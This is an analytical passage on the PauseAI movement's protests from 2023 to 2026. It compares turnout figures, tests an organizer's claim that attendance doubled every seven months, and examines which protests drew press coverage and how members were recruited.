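The protest helped PauseAI prepare the letter. The group had already worked out its three demands, assembled the evidence and brought many of its most active volunteers together for training. Some of them may have later emailed their MPs. But PauseAI could have done all of this without protesting outside Google's offices, because the accusation rested on published documents and earlier reporting.

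The debate depended even more on private work. PauseAI UK needed an MP willing to apply for the debate, and Mohamed had signed the letter less than four months earlier. He may have come into contact with the group through the letter, or he may have signed because he already knew the group. PauseAI helped with the debate by providing proposals, a briefing and draft speeches.

Mohamed told MPs that "a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies", a line that may have come from the protest. Business Insider's headline that summer made a similar comparison with sandwich shops. Other campaigners often use it too, so he could also have heard it from them or read it in PauseAI's briefing.

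## Turnout, press coverage and recruitment compared

Before 2026, no PauseAI protest with a known count drew more than about 60 people to one place. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, and about 1,000 in November. Press coverage of the earlier protests depended little on their size and more on whether a well-known AI company was nearby and in the news. PauseAI has published very little about how its members joined, and its largest known surge of sign-ups followed news stories, not a protest.

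### The protests side by side

The table below covers the protests from 2023 to 2025 that have a turnout figure or known press coverage. The turnout figure for June 2025 comes from Shu (2025), *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)*, and the one for December 2025 comes from PauseAI. PauseAI lists the protests at University College London (UCL) and Meta as unofficial.

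| Date | Place | Target or occasion | Turnout and its source | Best-known coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 22 May 2023 | London | Google DeepMind | 2 (Islington Tribune) | Islington Tribune |
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels | Microsoft | 5 (Politico) | Politico |
| 24 May 2023 | London | Sam Altman's talk at UCL | "a handful" (The Verge) | The Verge |
| 29 September 2023 | San Francisco | Meta | no count | IEEE Spectrum |
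| 21 October 2023 | 7 announced locations | British AI summit | 30 to 40 in San Francisco (a participant) | Westminster Extra, a preview |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | British AI summit | "a small group" (The Oxford Scientist) | New Scientist |
| 12 February 2024 | San Francisco | OpenAI | "dozens" (VentureBeat) | VentureBeat |
| 13 May 2024 | Up to 14 cities | Seoul summit | about 20 in London (TIME, WIRED); about 12 in San Francisco (KQED) | TIME, WIRED |
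| 7 to 11 February 2025 | 18 announced cities | Paris summit | about 20 in London (Valentine Jones) | The Age and The Sydney Morning Herald, a preview |
| 30 June 2025 | London | Google DeepMind | about 60 (Shu) | Business Insider |
| 13 December 2025 | Amsterdam | ASML and the Dutch government | about 25 (PauseAI) | none known |

Most of these turnout figures come from journalists, so a protest that no reporter attended usually has no count. Many small protests are therefore missing from the comparison, which may understate how much turnout affects press coverage.

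### New York, Pittsburgh and Amsterdam

Two American protests are hard to date. According to PauseAI NYC's *Summit of the Future Demonstration*, one was planned for 22 and 23 September at United Nations headquarters in support of the Global Digital Compact, which includes proposals for international cooperation on AI. Governments adopted the compact in 2024, so the demonstration dates from that year. The event page gives the time as midnight on the first day to 11:59 p.m. on the second, which suggests that the organizers had not yet set a time.

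PauseAI's separate page, titled "PauseAI UN Demonstration", gives no date for a protest. The New York volunteers last updated it on 18 September of an unstated year and filled it with tasks such as emailing elected officials and attending monthly meetings. There is no good evidence that PauseAI protested at the United Nations in 2025.

PauseAI Pittsburgh invited people to a protest in Liberty Avenue Park in support of a global pause. The event page is undated, but it mentions companies' spending commitments from January 2025, so it was written then or later. Pittsburgh was not among the 18 cities that PauseAI announced for the Paris summit, so the event was probably local. Nobody seems to have published a turnout count.

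This event is easy to confuse with the much better-known Pittsburgh protests of 15 July 2025, when President Trump spoke at a summit on energy and AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Shu attributes those protests to student organizations and does not mention PauseAI in connection with them. The organizations' complaints included cuts to research funding and the loss of international students' visas, according to Axios' *Trump visit sparks protests at Pittsburgh AI summit* (2025).

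On 13 December 2025, PauseAI protested in Amsterdam against ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Its earlier protests had concentrated on governments and AI companies, although it had long argued that halting the supply of chips could bring about a pause. PauseAI wanted the Dutch government to let ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept independent inspection and require the same of their own business customers. It argued that ASML already refuses to sell to some countries for national security reasons, so restrictions on its customers would not be new.

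### The London march of February 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and two other groups marched through King's Cross, from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. Pull the Plug, founded a few months earlier, campaigns against harm that AI is already doing, and Assemble promotes citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people debate a policy question. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) asked the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, and said that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done so in principle.

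PauseAI put the crowd at more than 300. Transformer reported about 300 people at the peak. It also gave Pull the Plug's total of 500 for the whole day, which included a discussion after the march. PauseAI later wrote in an index of its web pages that "around 500 people marched", which seems to present the day's total as the number of marchers. The lower figure is better for comparison with earlier protests, because reporters at those probably counted the people they could see at one time.

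The march was much larger than registrations had suggested. PauseAI's sign-up page showed 92 people on 5 February, a little over three weeks before the march. More must have registered later, and Pull the Plug was also recruiting.

Many of the marchers had come for reasons other than a pause. Transformer's reporter met picture-book authors and illustrators who feared that AI would copy their work and replace them, and others who worried about data centers' water use. The reporter asked several people about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had dominated AI news that week, and none had been following it. The march evidently drew people from well outside the groups that follow AI closely.

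Joseph Miller says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers there. He does not explain how he divided the crowd, and some people may have supported both. PauseAI's leaders say that in the discussion afterwards, people who had come because of concerns about present harms came to accept the idea of a pause, but no independent account confirms this.

### Do the protests double every seven months?

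In *One year of PauseAI UK*, written in June 2026, Miller says that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months. He calls this growth "(very) roughly exponential" but does not show how he calculated it. The claim matters to his plans because a movement that kept doubling at that rate would grow more than tenfold in two years.

London has four usable estimates from before he wrote: about 20 people in May 2024, about 20 in February 2025, about 60 in June 2025 and about 300 in February 2026. To find a doubling time, divide the months between two protests by the number of times the crowd doubled, which is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor:

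doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later turnout ÷ earlier turnout)

Between May 2024 and June 2025, for example, the crowd tripled. That is 1.58 doublings in 13.6 months, or one every 8.6 months.

| Period | Turnout | Months | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to February 2025 | 20 to 20 | 8.9 | 0 | no growth |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | 20 to 60 | 13.6 | 1.58 | 8.6 months |
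| May 2024 to February 2026, everyone | 20 to 300 | 21.6 | 3.91 | 5.5 months |
| May 2024 to February 2026, PauseAI's half | 20 to 150 | 21.6 | 2.91 | 7.4 months |

Seven months is within this range. A trend line through all four estimates, rather than only the first and last, gives 5.4 months if everyone at the February 2026 march is counted and 7.0 months if only PauseAI's half is. Miller may have done something similar. His figure fairly describes these four protests, but they are weak evidence that attendance was growing steadily.

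The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. About 20 people came in both May 2024 and February 2025, but measuring from February 2025 shortens the doubling time up to the 2026 march from 5.5 months to 3.2. The attendance estimates are also rough. If 50 people came in June 2025 instead of 60, the doubling time from May 2024 to June 2025 rises from 8.6 months to 10.3.

A bigger problem is that the organizers changed how they recruited protesters. Attendance did not grow for nine months, then jumped twice: in June 2025, when PauseAI UK held its protest the day after a conference that had brought volunteers to London from abroad, and in February 2026, when it shared the work with another group. Each method could raise attendance once without starting a trend. With so few data points, two jumps are hard to distinguish from steady doubling.

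The list of four protests is also incomplete. The event page for PauseAI's London protest in November 2024 shows only ten people, and including that protest would make the growth look less regular. Miller probably has other figures too, since he says only that the largest protest before June 2025 had "fewer than 50 attendees".

### The protests after June 2026

The next large London march took place after Miller made his claim, so it provides a test of it. On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, the prime minister's office and residence, to demand a treaty. About 1,000 people took part, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same number. Neither report identifies who counted the marchers,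 so both figures may come from the organizers.

If turnout had doubled every seven months, February's 300 protesters would have become about 710 by November, or about 360 counting only PauseAI's half. The November march was larger than either figure. It also easily met the target Miller had set in June of holding a protest at least twice the size of February's within about six months.

That is weak evidence for steady doubling, because in between, in September, there was a burst of news about AI agents hacking companies and about the risk of human extinction. On 15 September, PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that the campaign had grown along "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI" until the week before, when everything suddenly changed. By his account, the earlier trend no longer held when 1,000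 people marched in November.

Other groups also drew crowds. In March 2026, about 150 people joined a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race, according to an estimate in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, written by one of the speakers. The organizers included Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. Mills reported that on 5 December, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along the same London route that PauseAI UK had used two weeks earlier.

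The December march called for regulation and democratic oversight rather than a pause, according to Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which lets supporters choose a bloc, such as climate, anti-racist or trade union. The march's turnout suggests that Pull the Plug could draw a crowd without PauseAI, which is a good reason not to credit PauseAI with everyone who marched in February.

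### Which protests the press reported

Local newspapers in London followed PauseAI for the longest time. The Islington Tribune and its sister paper Westminster Extra covered the first protest, held by two people, and were still reporting on the campaign in September 2026. They previewed or reported on protests at companies, at a summit and outside Parliament, but there is no known article by either paper about the June and July 2023 pickets.

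Technology and trade publications mostly covered protests that targeted AI companies. PauseAI's press page lists six articles about its February 2024 protest at OpenAI, more than for any other protest. Not all six were independent reports, since The Decoder's article, for example, drew on VentureBeat's.

Outlets with a large general readership covered the protests less often. Politico wrote about the Brussels protest in 2023, TIME about the international protests in May 2024, and Business Insider about the Google DeepMind protest in June 2025. PauseAI's leaders say the BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the February 2026 march.

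Miller also lists The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the papers that covered that march. PauseAI's leaders say instead that those papers were among several that used pictures of the placards to illustrate articles about public concern over AI. Such pictures put PauseAI's demand in front of many readers, but they are not reports of a protest.

Four things might explain which protests got reported beyond the local press:

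| Explanation | Protests that fit | Protests that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cities | May 2024, in up to 14 cities | October 2023 and February 2025, with 7 and 18 announced, got little coverage |
| Novelty | Brussels and UCL in 2023; Meta, which Elmore thought the first of its kind in the United States | London ministries in summer 2023 got none; Google DeepMind in June 2025 got plenty |
| A specific charge against a company | Meta, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind in June 2025 | Brussels and May 2024 got coverage without one |
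| Size | London in February 2026 | Brussels got a long article with 5 people; San Francisco in October 2023 got almost nothing with 30 to 40 |

Protests that accused a company of something it had recently done had the best record of press coverage, and all three got coverage beyond the local press. The Amsterdam protest does not contradict this, because PauseAI asked ASML to change whom it supplies and did not accuse it of breaking a promise or a rule. But accusations cannot explain why reporters came to the protests in Brussels and at UCL in 2023, or at OpenAI's office in May 2024.

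Those three protests also each took place where an AI company was already making news. Microsoft was holding an event, Altman was giving a talk and OpenAI was launching a model. The Downing Street protest of September 2026 had a similar advantage. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) put an Anthropic researcher's warning in the headline and presented the protesters as taking it to the government.

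The summits were also newsworthy, but they did much less to help the protests get press coverage, probably because reporters there had many other people to write about. The main exception is TIME's May 2024 article, which reported protests in thirteen countries.

Turnout may start to affect press coverage once a crowd reaches the hundreds. PauseAI announced the October 2023 protests as the largest ever and the June 2025 protest as its biggest yet, and it made similar claims about the marches of February and November 2026. Each claim was probably true, but a record turnout of 60 people is not very newsworthy by itself.

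This comparison is based on about a dozen protests, several of which had more than one of these advantages. Coverage in other languages is also easier to miss, so the protests in Amsterdam or São Paulo may have received more attention than the table shows.

### How people came to join

PauseAI intends its protests to bring in members. In Pittsburgh, the organizers planned to encourage passersby to join. But there seems to be no published survey of how members found the network, and no count of members before and after any protest. PauseAI's leaders wrote in 2026 that they had no way of tracking participation until a recent email campaign gave them their first real figures.

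The available figures measure different things. About 140 people had joined the Discord server by the time of the Brussels protest in May 2023. In late 2025 PauseAI said it had 15 national chapters, although its staff page from about that time names people from national organizations in only ten countries. By mid-2026 about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month, and the French chapter had more than a hundred paying members. The network clearly grew, but these figures don't measure how much of the growth came from protests.

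Miller is the most striking example of someone who came to a protest and stayed. He told Foot about the first one, which Alistair Stewart organized: "I showed up. There were just the two of us." Miller went on to run PauseAI UK and organize its largest marches. If that first protest drew him in, it did more for the network than many larger ones. But he does not say how he heard about it or whether he would have joined anyway.

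Anthony Bailey may be another case. TIME quoted a protester of that name in London in May 2024, and PauseAI's staff page later listed an Anthony Bailey as head of its software team. They are probably the same person, but he may already have been a volunteer when he spoke to TIME.

Most protesters seem to come because they know someone involved. At the San Francisco protest of October 2023, one participant already knew roughly 80% of the others. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports the impression that "virtually everyone" at the March 2026 march was there through a personal connection, despite all the flyers.

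The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign for Black voting rights in Mississippi. He found that the main differences between those who went and those who withdrew were that those who went had more friends among the participants and more experience of activism. Strength of belief made less difference. Protesting about AI carries far less risk, but if personal ties matter as much there, a few dozen volunteers who each bring a friend may recruit more people than thousands of leaflets.

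News can reach far more people than friends can. Foot reported in September 2026 that tens of thousands had signed up to the campaign within days of the stories about hacking and extinction. They signed up before the Downing Street protest, so the protest cannot have caused the increase. Signing up also takes much less effort than protesting. Even if only 20,000 people had signed up, and they included everyone who marched in November, only one in twenty of them would have marched.

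Miller wrote in June that he expected progress in AI to be "the primary driver of our growth", because each advance would alarm more people. He thinks PauseAI UK's job is to organize people who are already worried and give them something useful to do. Under the network's older plan, protests were supposed to make people aware of the danger in the first place.

Organizers have better evidence that their conferences trained and motivated people. PauseAI's leaders say about 80 people from fifteen countries attended the second PauseCon, in Brussels in February 2026, and that participants founded a Belgian chapter within weeks. On the last afternoon of the conference, participants joined a PauseAI demonstration outside the European Parliament. Many had made signs for it in a workshop that weekend. Participants in the London conference the year before had also joined a PauseAI demonstration.

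No known figures link donations to a protest either. PauseAI UK was close to running out of money in June 2026, just over three months after leading what was then its largest march. It had only recently begun to raise its own funds, so the march was not much of a test of whether protests attract donors. Within a week of publishing his review of the year, Miller reported about £5,000 in donations toward annual costs of around £100,000.
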